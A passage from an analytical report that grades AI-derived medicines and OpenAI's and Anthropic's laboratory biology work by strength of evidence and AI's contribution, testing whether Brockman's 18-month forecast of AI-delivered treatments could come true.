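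The true advantage is probably well below the reported 119 millilitres, which came from the best of three doses in a very small group. Nerandomilast, the most recently approved IPF medicine, preserved about 69 millilitres compared with placebo over a full year in a Phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients, according to AJMC (2025). Some other evidence supports rentosertib. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that blood markers of scarring fell in the same small group of rentosertib patients, and *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different TNIK blocker reduced lung scarring in mice with radiation-damaged lungs. These findings make TNIK a more believable target but give little indication of how much patients will gain.

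Rentosertib therefore barely meets the standard for an evidence grade of 6. The Phase 2a trial showed that patients could tolerate the molecule for 12 weeks, and it gave good reason to run a bigger trial. In *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, McTiernan (2026) is too generous in writing that the Phase 2a trial answered whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule.

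The bigger trial, a Phase 3, has begun, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its first patient on 9 September. Insilico plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres, give them rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast they lose lung capacity. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, which is six months after Brockman's window closes. The first results should follow in December 2029, and approval could come in September 2030 at the earliest.

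For AI's share, rentosertib gets an A, because software supplied both the target and the molecule. People set the filters, chose the pocket, and made and tested the compounds, but without the two programs they would have had a different target or none. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* points out that Insilico's patents name only human inventors. This doesn't lower the grade, because a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a natural person can be an inventor, so the patents would name people however much the software had done.

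By Insilico's own figures, AI brought the medicine forward by one to two and a half years. The work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing the drug candidate. In *AI Meets IPF*, on Springer Nature Communities, the company puts the industry average from the start of a project to a candidate at two and a half to four years. Using AI to choose the target may have saved more time. Drugs that block TNIK already existed, so somebody might eventually have tried one in IPF, but that could have taken many years.

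The time saved looks smaller next to the length of the whole project. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come nearly 11 years later, which is within the usual range for a new medicine. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the search for a candidate. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," Proffitt quotes him.

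### Zasocitinib: when is computing AI?

The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger, but the case for calling it a product of AI is weaker. It is a daily pill that treats plaque psoriasis, in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too fast and form itchy, scaly patches. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion up front.

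In Phase 3, the strictest measure was the share of patients whose skin was completely clear after 16 weeks:

| Trial | Patients | Zasocitinib | Other pill | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude 3001 | 693 | 33.4% | 2.9% (apremilast) | 0.7% |
| Latitude 3002 | 1,108 | 25.2% | 4.3% (apremilast) | 1.1% |
| Latitude Atlas | 606 | 36.5% | 13.9% (deucravacitinib) | No placebo group |

Takeda's *Zasocitinib's Promising Phase 3 Psoriasis Results* (2026) gives the figures for the first two trials and the size of the third. The third trial's percentages come from *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) by Linda Stein Gold, who led that trial. Complete clearance is hardly a surrogate, because patients can see it themselves. The groups are also large enough to rule out chance. However, in the first two trials 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had a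 serious adverse event within 16 weeks, against less than 1 per cent on placebo.

The pill controls the disease but does not cure it, even when the skin clears. In Latitude 3002, more than 90 per cent of patients who were doing well at week 40 and stayed on the pill were still doing well at week 60. The trial's official title also mentions "a Withdrawal and Retreatment Period", which would make little sense if the researchers expected 40 weeks of pills to cure the disease.

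The drug's evidence grade is 7, and FDA approval could soon raise it to 8. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027. Approval would probably bring headlines about the first AI drug, but it would not by itself satisfy the middle reading, even if everyone agreed that AI had designed the molecule, because Takeda published the trial results before the forecast window opened.

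It is disputed whether AI designed it. According to IntuitionLabs, the molecule came from physics-based modelling that Nimbus and Schrödinger began around 2016, using a method called free energy perturbation. The method estimates whether swapping one group of atoms in a molecule for another would make the molecule bind more tightly to the protein TYK2. A program simulates the molecule, the protein and the surrounding water, using equations for the forces between atoms. It gradually turns the old version of the molecule into the new one, once inside the protein and once in water alone, and compares the energy that each change takes. A difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole means binding that is ten times stronger or weaker. The method is often wrong by around 1 kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of five in binding strength, but that is accurate enough to help chemists decide which of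 a thousand ideas to make.

Takeda calls this AI. In an interview with Dermatology Times, Graham Heap, who leads the company's zasocitinib programme, credits AI with letting researchers "massively increase the throughput" of compounds they design and screen. Another page on the site is titled *AI-Driven Chemistry*. There is a case for the label, since the simulations replaced much of the trial and error by expert chemists, and people called chess computers AI even when they mostly searched through moves and learned nothing.

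However, a simulation of this kind applies equations that people wrote, whereas systems such as AlphaFold and GPT-6 learned their task from data. The difference is a little blurred, since scientists tune the equations to fit measurements. Nimbus seems to see a difference too, since LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), the company's account of its methods, lists physics-based design and machine learning separately. If Schrödinger's simulations do count as AI, the first AI drug may have arrived by 2018, when the FDA approved ivosidenib, a leukaemia medicine from one of Schrödinger's partners.

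The narrower definition is better for judging Brockman, because his confidence rests on the recent progress of models that learn, and a simulation method from before ChatGPT can't show whether he was right about them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus also used machine learning alongside the physics, so C is a fair grade. A document showing that a trained model had proposed the molecule, or the feature that makes it so selective, would raise the grade to a B.

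AI had no part in choosing the target, TYK2, which human genetics had already pointed to. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, since 2022. Without Nimbus's computers, patients would still have had that pill, but not a better one. The Latitude Atlas trial measures the difference unusually directly, and about 23 more people in every hundred had completely clear skin on the better pill. No trial can show how much of that difference is due to the simulations, how much to machine learning and how much to the chemists.

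### Baricitinib: an old medicine for a new disease

Eli Lilly was already selling baricitinib as an arthritis pill when Covid-19 appeared, having won FDA approval for it in 2018. On 4 February 2020, five weeks after China first reported the outbreak, Peter Richardson and colleagues at the London company BenevolentAI proposed the drug as a Covid treatment in a letter to *The Lancet*.

They had searched the company's knowledge graph, a huge database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases that machine learning had helped extract from the scientific literature. An enzyme called AAK1 helps regulate the route by which the virus probably enters lung cells, so they looked for medicines that block it. The graph held 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the enzyme strongly. Several of these were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib was much easier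 to tolerate, and its normal dose looked high enough to work. It also calms inflammation, which they thought would help patients' lungs.

Three large randomised trials followed. The US National Institutes of Health ran the first with 1,033 hospital patients. Adding baricitinib to the antiviral remdesivir shortened the median recovery time from eight days to seven, and from 18 days to 10 for patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask. Lilly's trial in 1,525 patients missed its primary endpoint because chance could explain the difference between the 27.8 per cent of patients who got worse on baricitinib and the 30.5 per cent who did on placebo. But 8 per cent of the baricitinib group died within 28 days, compared with 13 per cent of the placebo group.

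A striking result on a secondary endpoint needs confirming, and the British RECOVERY trial confirmed this one in 8,156 patients in ordinary hospitals. Baricitinib reduced deaths within 28 days from 14 per cent to 12. The effect was smaller than in Lilly's trial, perhaps because nearly all the patients were already taking steroids, which also calm inflammation. Treatment still saved roughly one life for every 80 people treated. The FDA authorised the drug for emergency use in November 2020 and fully approved it for hospital patients with severe Covid in May 2022.

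The evidence grade is 9. Baricitinib makes Covid patients more likely to survive, and death is an unambiguous endpoint. The drug isn't a cure, because most patients recover without it, but it would easily have met the standard of the middle reading.

BenevolentAI's software earns a B for the idea of using baricitinib. People defined the search and made the final choice, and the software's antiviral theory may not be why the drug works. Most of the benefit probably comes from calming inflammation, which doctors already knew baricitinib could do, so they would very likely have tried it or something similar before long. Researchers in Wuhan began a small randomised trial of a related drug, ruxolitinib, that February, probably too soon for the *Lancet* letter to have prompted it. AI may therefore have brought the treatment forward by a few months at most, though a few months mattered a great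 deal in 2020.

Of the three cases, only this one shows that an 18-month forecast can come true. BenevolentAI published its idea in February 2020, and US doctors had emergency permission to act on it nine months later. But the pandemic made the trials unusually quick, as it did for the Covid vaccines.

### Where the three medicines stand

The grid places each medicine by its evidence and by AI's share. The top right corner is empty because none of the medicines both owes its target and molecule to AI and helps patients in ordinary care. The AI work behind all three medicines came before ChatGPT, so the grid shows more about how slowly medicines move up the evidence scale than about what the models of 2026 can do.

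| Evidence | D: saved work | C: helped choose or improve | B: supplied one essential part | A: supplied target and molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Ordinary care | | | Baricitinib for Covid-19 (perhaps a few months sooner) | |
| 8. Approval | | | | |
| 7. Phase 3 | | Zasocitinib for psoriasis (a better pill than the existing one) | Zasocitinib, if physics-based simulation counts as AI | |
| 6. Phase 2 | | | | Rentosertib for lung fibrosis (at least a year sooner, if it works) |

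## OpenAI's work on drug discovery and laboratory biology

OpenAI had no part in rentosertib, zasocitinib or baricitinib. Its own work in biology is newer, and Brockman probably had some of it in mind when he promised "real delivery". It includes tools that drug companies pay to use and laboratory experiments that OpenAI ran with partners. None of the experiments has gone beyond step 3 on the evidence scale, which is an effect in living cells.

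Most of these results came out before 4 November 2026, so they can't make the forecast true by themselves. But they show how far OpenAI had got when the forecast window opened, and what still had to happen for the forecast to come true.

### GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a version of its GPT models for life scientists. Researchers can ask it in plain English to review papers, plan experiments or analyse data. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a free add-on for Codex, the company's coding program, that connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases.

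In a demonstration from the June update, a scientist has data on fragments of tumour DNA from patients' blood. The software charts the mutations and narrows the search to one called KRAS G12C, which drives some lung cancers. It then looks up which drugs block the mutated protein and how tumours become resistant to them, displays the protein's structure and suggests next steps. This could save a researcher days of work. However, regulators approved the first drug against KRAS G12C in 2021, so the demonstration shows the software finding existing knowledge faster rather than making a discovery.

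OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind because a model that is good at biology could also help someone make a biological weapon. At first only approved organisations in the United States could use it. OpenAI opened it to approved organisations elsewhere in June, ended the preview stage on 11 September and started charging its published prices on 5 October. Even after this general release, customers have to show that they do legitimate research and have safeguards against misuse.

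The first partners included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, and the Allen Institute, which does biological research. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk joined in June. Its head of AI for research, Mishal Patel, welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery, which suggests the project was just starting. On its launch and update pages, OpenAI reports partnerships and test scores, but no new drug target or molecule.

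The most informative test at the launch used data from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI. Dyno supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It had to predict how well sequences would work and write new ones. OpenAI compared its results with 57 scores that human experts had earned earlier. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95 per cent of the experts at prediction and about 84 per cent at writing sequences.

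Taking the best of ten attempts gives the model a considerable advantage. If the model were no better than a typical expert in the group, and its attempts varied as much as the experts' scores, its best attempt would beat 10/11 of the experts on average, or about 91 per cent. By that standard, the model did well at prediction and rather poorly at writing sequences. The standard is a little harsh, since ten attempts by one model probably vary less than the work of 57 people.

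OpenAI updated the model on 3 June, a date given in Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the new version with GPT-5.5, the company's general model at the time:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Reason about molecules that might become drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
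| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Predict how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |

The first two leads are small. The lead in medicinal chemistry would amount to two or three extra right answers on a test of 100 questions. LabWorkBench is better evidence of progress because the lead is larger and the data are private, though OpenAI designed all three tests. GPT-Rosalind also used 31 per cent fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for the genetic analyses, which makes them cheaper to run.

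OpenAI also built a broader test, LifeSciBench, for which scientists wrote and reviewed the questions. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues that real research rarely looks like a question about a single fact, because scientists must work with incomplete evidence and conflicting results. That is a good reason to build a better test, and not to expect much from a model just because it scores well on a simpler one.

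GPT-Rosalind has no number on the evidence scale because it isn't a treatment. It could satisfy the weak reading if a customer used it to find a new target or molecule, confirmed the finding in a laboratory and published the details by May 2028. A customer might miss that deadline because drug companies seldom discuss early projects. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so one that Novo Nordisk first filed in December 2026 might stay private until June 2028, a month too late.

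### MedChemBench and the choice of a molecule

On 20 November 2026, 16 days after Brockman spoke, OpenAI published a fuller account of MedChemBench with scores for its newer models. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes the benchmark as a test of how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose which compounds to test next.

The test has 99 questions, which draw on 117 papers and patents and involve 761 different molecules. Most questions describe a real project partway through, including the target, the researchers' goals, the compounds they had already tried and some of the results. The model may then have to assemble a molecule from its parts, explain why the chemists preferred one compound, rank several compounds or predict their properties.

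GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, earned 84.5 per cent of the available credit on MedChemBench. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2 per cent.

OpenAI seems to have changed the test's questions or marking between June and November, because GPT-5.5 scored 25.1 per cent in June and its close successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored more than twice that in November. OpenAI said in June that the test included planning how to make a molecule, but the four parts it graded in November do not include this. The phrase "available credit" also suggests that a partly correct answer now earns some credit. The scores therefore don't show that OpenAI's models became three times as good between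 June and November. The 26-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is a fairer measure of progress, because both took the same version.

One question shows where the newer models have improved. It required joining a central structure to two side pieces while keeping an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of only 15 atoms. GPT-5.6 Luna, another older model, also failed every time, producing two fragments with no bond between them.

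But the overall score combines strong and weak results. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4 per cent of the credit for molecular structure, but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. Drawing a molecule correctly is a basic skill for a chemist. Choosing the next compound has much more bearing on whether a project succeeds, since each wrong choice can waste weeks of laboratory work.

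The choice is often hard because no compound is best at everything. One question came from research on PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers hope to block. The model had to predict how three related compounds would behave without seeing the later experiments, which OpenAI withheld. In those experiments, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 inside cells at a lower concentration, but compound 24 passed through cell barriers more easily and liver enzymes broke it down more slowly. Insilico's chemists faced a similar trade-off on the way to rentosertib.

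OpenAI said the scores cannot establish whether a model can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions, and it could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the published answers. However, each model had to answer in a single attempt, without tools or new experimental results. A chemist using GPT-6.2 at work would let it run calculations and correct its mistakes, so it might do better there than on the test.

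All this is step 1 evidence, a computer's predictions about molecules already made by other people. Even a perfect score in 2028 would not satisfy the weak reading, which requires a new result supported by laboratory experiments.

### The proteins that GPT-6 designed

Four days later, on 24 November, OpenAI published an experiment that did include laboratory work. The paper, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology: Beyond Specialized Models*, came with a summary, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The researchers tested whether a general model could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without using a specialised biology model.

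In the main experiment, the then-unreleased GPT-6.2 designed binders for five target proteins. It received each target's three-dimensional structure and had to invent a small protein that would fit against it. For the target IL-7Rα, it first proposed two ways the proteins might touch, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that contact. Users could also give it instructions in words, such as how many spiral sections the protein should have or which amino acid should be buried when it binds.

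GPT-6.2 did only part of the work. A specialised model chose the amino acid sequence that should fold into each shape, and specialised software predicted which designs were most promising. OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, then made 322 of the designs and tested whether they attached to their targets. Thirty-five did, or 10.9 per cent.

Every target got at least one binder, but more than half of the 35 binders were for IL-17A. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Doctors already use antibodies that block IL-17A to treat psoriasis, and ones that block VEGF-A or PD-L1 to treat cancer. Well-known targets are sensible for testing a method because researchers can buy the proteins and know how they behave, but another binder for one of them is still some way from being a new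 treatment.

A success rate of 10.9 per cent is respectable for proteins that nobody had made before, but it is lower than the 19 per cent that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved on five targets in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI acknowledged this and pointed out that the rate depends on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing and on what they count as binding. That is a fair point, and it applies to good results as much as to bad ones. A proper comparison would use the same targets, screening software and laboratory for both models, without telling the laboratory which model designed each protein.

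凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) was sceptical of the preprint's title. Its editor argued that the claim to need no specialised model holds only for the first half of the process, and suggested that the paper might interest investors more than medicinal chemists. According to the article, a company with a GPT-6 subscription could stop paying separately for specialised design tools, but this argument is weak because RFdiffusion and many of its rivals are open-source. GPT-6's advantage is more likely to be that a biologist can tell it in ordinary language what to change.

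A second set of experiments started with antibodies that already worked. GPT-6.2 redesigned the loops that six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, use to grip their target. Of 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) still bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five antibodies that doctors use as medicines, 66 per cent still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9 per cent because the model was altering proteins that already bound their target. Such changes can still be useful, for example if the original antibody is unstable or hard to manufacture.

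OpenAI also ran tests on computers alone. In one, a model had to design a new protein around a fixed piece, such as the part of an enzyme that does the chemical work. OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. In another test, GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly on proteins in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the specialised program DiffDock-L. But as oaoage notes, OpenAI warned that memory of known structures may have improved some scores. The GPT models were also weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

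The binders reach step 2 because Onava's tests show that some of them attach to their targets. The tests do not show whether they attach only to those targets, remain stable in the body or change what a cell does. The work came out 20 days after the forecast window opened, so it is recent enough to count, and it has laboratory support. Whether it satisfies the weak reading would depend on the panel of specialists. They might be impressed that a model trained mainly on text and code can design proteins at all, but they would probably hesitate to call it one of the year's most important results in protein design, because a rival had reported a much higher success rate three months earlier.

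### How Anthropic's binders compare

The rival was Anthropic, whose model Claude took a different approach. It ran specialised models, as a human protein designer would, instead of inventing the proteins' shapes by its own reasoning. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that two versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked for 24 or 48 hours at a time without human help on any design decision.

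Claude read about each target, decided which part of its surface to aim at and installed the design programs from their public sources. It generated candidates, scored them with several structure-prediction models, tried to improve the best ones and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs for each target. People chose the targets, paid for computing and ordered the proteins.

They had also written Claude a prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of it explained how an expert runs such a project, and the rest covered practical matters such as budgeting computer time and checking the work of other Claude agents. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can apply an expert's method on its own, but it doesn't show that Claude would have thought of the method.

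Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made and tested the designs. Neither knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable results. Among the other 15, Claude found binders for 14, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
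|---|---|---|
| What drew the protein's shape | GPT-6.2 | Specialised models, which Claude chose and ran |
| What chose the amino acids | A specialised model | Specialised models, which Claude chose and ran |
| Targets with at least one binder | 5 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) |
| Who tested them | Onava | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |

The table suggests that a drug company wanting binders now should let a general model operate specialised ones. The targets and the definitions of binding differed, so the table doesn't prove that Claude is the better protein designer. OpenAI's experiment is a better test of a general model's knowledge of proteins without help from specialised models, which matters if general models keep improving faster than specialised ones.

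Claude's ranking was also useful. Of the designs it placed first, 49 per cent bound, so a laboratory that could test only a few would have had good odds of finding one that bound. Claude also did better with more time for each target. The share of Mythos Preview's designs that succeeded was 26.7 per cent when it worked on 14 targets at once and 35.1 per cent when it worked on one at a time.

Claude's most striking result was for RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound to RBX1, compared with nine of 245 new designs in a recent open competition. Claude's best binder occupied half of the target at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, while the competition's winner needed 45 nanomolar on the same test plate. However, Claude's reading included reports from earlier design competitions, so it may have learned from other people's failures.

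The computing budget for a single target was $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford, and all the design models were open-source. With binders this cheap, companies and universities that used to lack the expertise will probably produce many more candidates for early testing. But this work has not made the later steps, from cell tests to clinical trials, cheaper or faster.

### Better laboratory methods

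OpenAI has also used its models to improve laboratory procedures. These improvements don't fit on the evidence scale because they aren't treatments, but they might speed up many projects a little.

The largest experiment took place at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company whose robots can run experiments with little human help. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. In this method, scientists break cells open, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA and a mixture of salts, energy sources and other chemicals. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another.

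GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots then ran the reactions and returned the results so that GPT-5 could propose better mixtures. After 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous lowest. People still had to prepare materials and look after the equipment.

The saving applies to one protein, a version of the green fluorescent protein from jellyfish. It is convenient because a robot can measure how much there is from the brightness of its glow. Other proteins may need a different mixture. Researchers mainly use the cell-free method to make small amounts for testing, so a 40 per cent saving would let them test more proteins on the same budget but would hardly change the price of a medicine or the length of a trial.

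The second experiment, with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, was on DNA cloning, a routine procedure in which biologists join pieces of DNA into a ring and put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. GPT-5 suggested changes to the procedure, scientists at Red Queen Bio tested them, and the model used the results to suggest more. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

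GPT-5's most original idea was to add two proteins that help loose ends of DNA pair up, which improved the joining step about 2.6 times. Most of the rest of the 79-fold increase, about 30-fold, came from handling the bacteria differently, including concentrating them before adding the DNA, which a good technician might also have tried. A biologist often needs only one correct clone and already gets it with the usual procedure, so a 79-fold increase doesn't make a project 79 times faster. It would help most when someone needs a huge number of different clones, for instance to test thousands of versions of a protein. OpenAI had invested in Red Queen Bio the month before, so it has a financial interest in the company.

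The third experiment was in chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports work with the company Molecule.one on the Chan–Lam coupling, in which copper helps join a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Many medicines contain such a bond, but the reaction often gives little product. GPT-5.4 found an additive that raised the yield for more than 80 per cent of the starting materials tested. This may be the most immediately useful of the three results, because chemists can use the additive without buying a robot. Its effect on medicine will still be indirect. Chemists may give up on a molecule they wanted to test when a reaction fails, and a more reliable reaction makes this happen less often.

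OpenAI published all three before the forecast window opened. A new result of this kind could satisfy the weak reading in 2027 if the panel considered it important to the field. A procedure that worked for hundreds of proteins and that other laboratories had begun to use might qualify, but a saving on a single protein probably wouldn't.

### Retro Biosciences and younger cells

OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, a Californian company that studies ageing, has gone furthest on the evidence scale. It builds on the scientist Shinya Yamanaka's 2006 discovery that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Such a cell can become almost any tissue, so scientists hope to use these cells to replace damaged tissue. But the process takes weeks, and very few of the cells complete it.

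OpenAI trained a model for the problem, GPT-4b micro. The company says it started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, its general model at the time, so that the new model would know biology broadly and also be able to redesign proteins. Retro's scientists used GPT-4b micro to propose new versions of two of Yamanaka's proteins, SOX2 and KLF4, and tested them in human fibroblasts, cells that help form connective tissue.

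In results from August 2025, cells with the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells with the natural proteins. Photographs taken after ten days showed more of the compact, round colonies that form as cells approach the stem-cell state. The redesigned proteins also seemed to help cells repair DNA damage.

This impressive piece of protein engineering is a step 3 result, and AI's share deserves a B because the model supplied the new sequences. However, markers are an indirect measure, like surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, so a 50-fold rise in a marker doesn't mean that 50 times as many cells became usable stem cells. Cells that have fully reverted to stem cells can also form tumours if they get into the body. A company would therefore have to turn them into the tissue it wants, remove any that failed to change and test the product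 in animals before treating patients.

Retro is also developing a medicine for people, an Alzheimer's pill called RTR242 that is meant to restore the process by which cells break down and recycle their waste. In 2025 the company was planning a first trial in Australia. The pill is separate from the work with GPT-4b micro, though the two could easily be confused in headlines. A first trial could not by itself show that the pill slows Alzheimer's. Trials that show this usually follow patients for about 18 months, which is the upper limit of Brockman's forecast. Even a good result would count towards his forecast only if Retro documented an essential contribution from AI.

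Altman has also put $180 million of his own money into Retro. His investment doesn't discredit the results, but it is a reason to want another laboratory to repeat them.

### Orchestra Bio and the Foundation's money

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the Napa session, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a start-up that builds AI agents to help drug companies manage drug development. Developing a medicine involves chemists, doctors, factories, regulators and outside contractors, who often keep their records in separate systems. OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra's software with GPT-Rosalind so that the same customers can use its products from the first idea to the later stages of development.

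This purchase deals with a part of the process that takes years and that most AI work on drugs doesn't address. If a trial starts three months late because a contractor is waiting for a document, better coordination could save those months. But it can't shorten the trial itself, and Insilico will still have to follow its rentosertib patients for 52 weeks.

Orchestra's software would get a D for AI's share, so it can't satisfy any of the three readings.

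The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to two causes, one of which was health and curing diseases. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, and made Alzheimer's disease an early priority in medicine. For comparison, the US National Institutes of Health spends over $45 billion a year on research of every kind.

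If the Foundation paid for a trial of a medicine that chemists had found without AI, a cure would be a wonderful use of its money but would not make Brockman right. A cure could count if the trial tested an idea that came from a model. The quickest route is repurposing, where the Foundation would fund a trial of a new use that a model had suggested for an existing drug. Such trials often struggle to find money because a company has little to gain from proving a new use for a cheap generic pill.

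### What each effort could achieve by May 2028

A protein that first bound to its target in late 2026 is unlikely to help a patient by May 2028. Companies usually need several years to get from a protein that binds to a first trial in people. Even if they took only one year, Phase 1 might start in early 2028 and end after the forecast window had closed.

| Effort | Evidence so far | Reading it could satisfy by May 2028 |
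|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | None of its own, as it is a tool | Weak, if a customer publishes a discovery and documents the model's part; middle only through an existing treatment |
| MedChemBench | Step 1 | None |
| GPT-6 proteins | Step 2 | Weak, if the panel agrees; a follow-up in animals would improve the chances |
| Ginkgo, Red Queen Bio and Molecule.one | None, as they improve methods | Weak, but only with a new and more general result |
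| Retro's redesigned proteins | Step 3 | Weak, with new results such as safe treatment of animals |
| Orchestra Bio | None, as it manages projects | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | None, as it provides money | Middle, if it funds a quick trial of a use that AI suggested for an old medicine |

The Claude proteins are also at step 2. A follow-up on them could satisfy the weak reading for AI in general, but it would not count for OpenAI alone.

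None of these projects could realistically meet the strong reading by May 2028. To meet the middle reading, everything in the table depends on existing treatments. Researchers might use GPT-Rosalind to identify one in early 2027, but they would then have about a year to organise a trial, recruit patients and report the outcome. That is possible for an illness that runs its course in weeks, such as a severe infection, but very unlikely for Alzheimer's disease.

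### What Brockman may have known in Napa

Two of these results, the MedChemBench scores and the protein study, appeared within three weeks of the forecast. Brockman may well have seen both before he went on stage, although he mentioned neither in the passages that circulated afterwards. Making hundreds of proteins and measuring their binding usually takes weeks, and Onava had completed two rounds, so OpenAI probably had at least some of the results by 4 November. Given his role in product development, Brockman would almost certainly have known about the purchase of Orchestra Bio.

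If Brockman did know about the proteins, his confidence is easier to understand. A model that OpenAI had not built for biology was designing molecules that worked in a test tube, and the company was running an even better one internally. Someone who had watched that happen over a few months could reasonably expect much more in the next 18. But the evidence would still have been at step 2, and most projects that reach that step never produce a medicine.

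He may also have known of something OpenAI has not published, such as a promising molecule from a partner, but outsiders have no reason to assume so. His own explanation was that OpenAI now needed to apply its models to the life sciences, which sounds more like a plan for future work than a description of results he had already seen.

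## OpenAI's health tools for patients and doctors

In Brockman's shorter route to treatment, AI helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis or finds a patient a treatment that already exists. The patient could benefit within weeks because no new drug is needed. OpenAI already has products for this, and hundreds of millions of people use them. But researchers in Kenya who ran a randomised trial of a tool built on one of OpenAI's models could not show that patients ended up healthier.

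### Consumers, clinicians and hospitals

In the September interview that 张 summarised, Brockman described three lines of health work at OpenAI. He said 300 million ordinary users ask ChatGPT about their health each week. Clinicians get a version tuned for their work. Hospitals buy the software directly, and OpenAI is connecting it to Epic, a records system that many American hospitals use.

Brockman expects the three lines to strengthen one another. He gave his wife's five-year search for a diagnosis as an example of what they could improve. According to Fortune (2026), Anna Brockman has POTS, a condition in which the heart races when a person stands up, and two other chronic diseases.

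OpenAI offered its consumer product, ChatGPT Health, to a limited group in January 2026 and opened a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to American adults on 23 July. Users can link data from their phones and records from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. ChatGPT can then compare a new blood test with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the product as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. It reports progress on tests that physicians helped to design and quotes a grateful user, but gives no figures on whether users became healthier.

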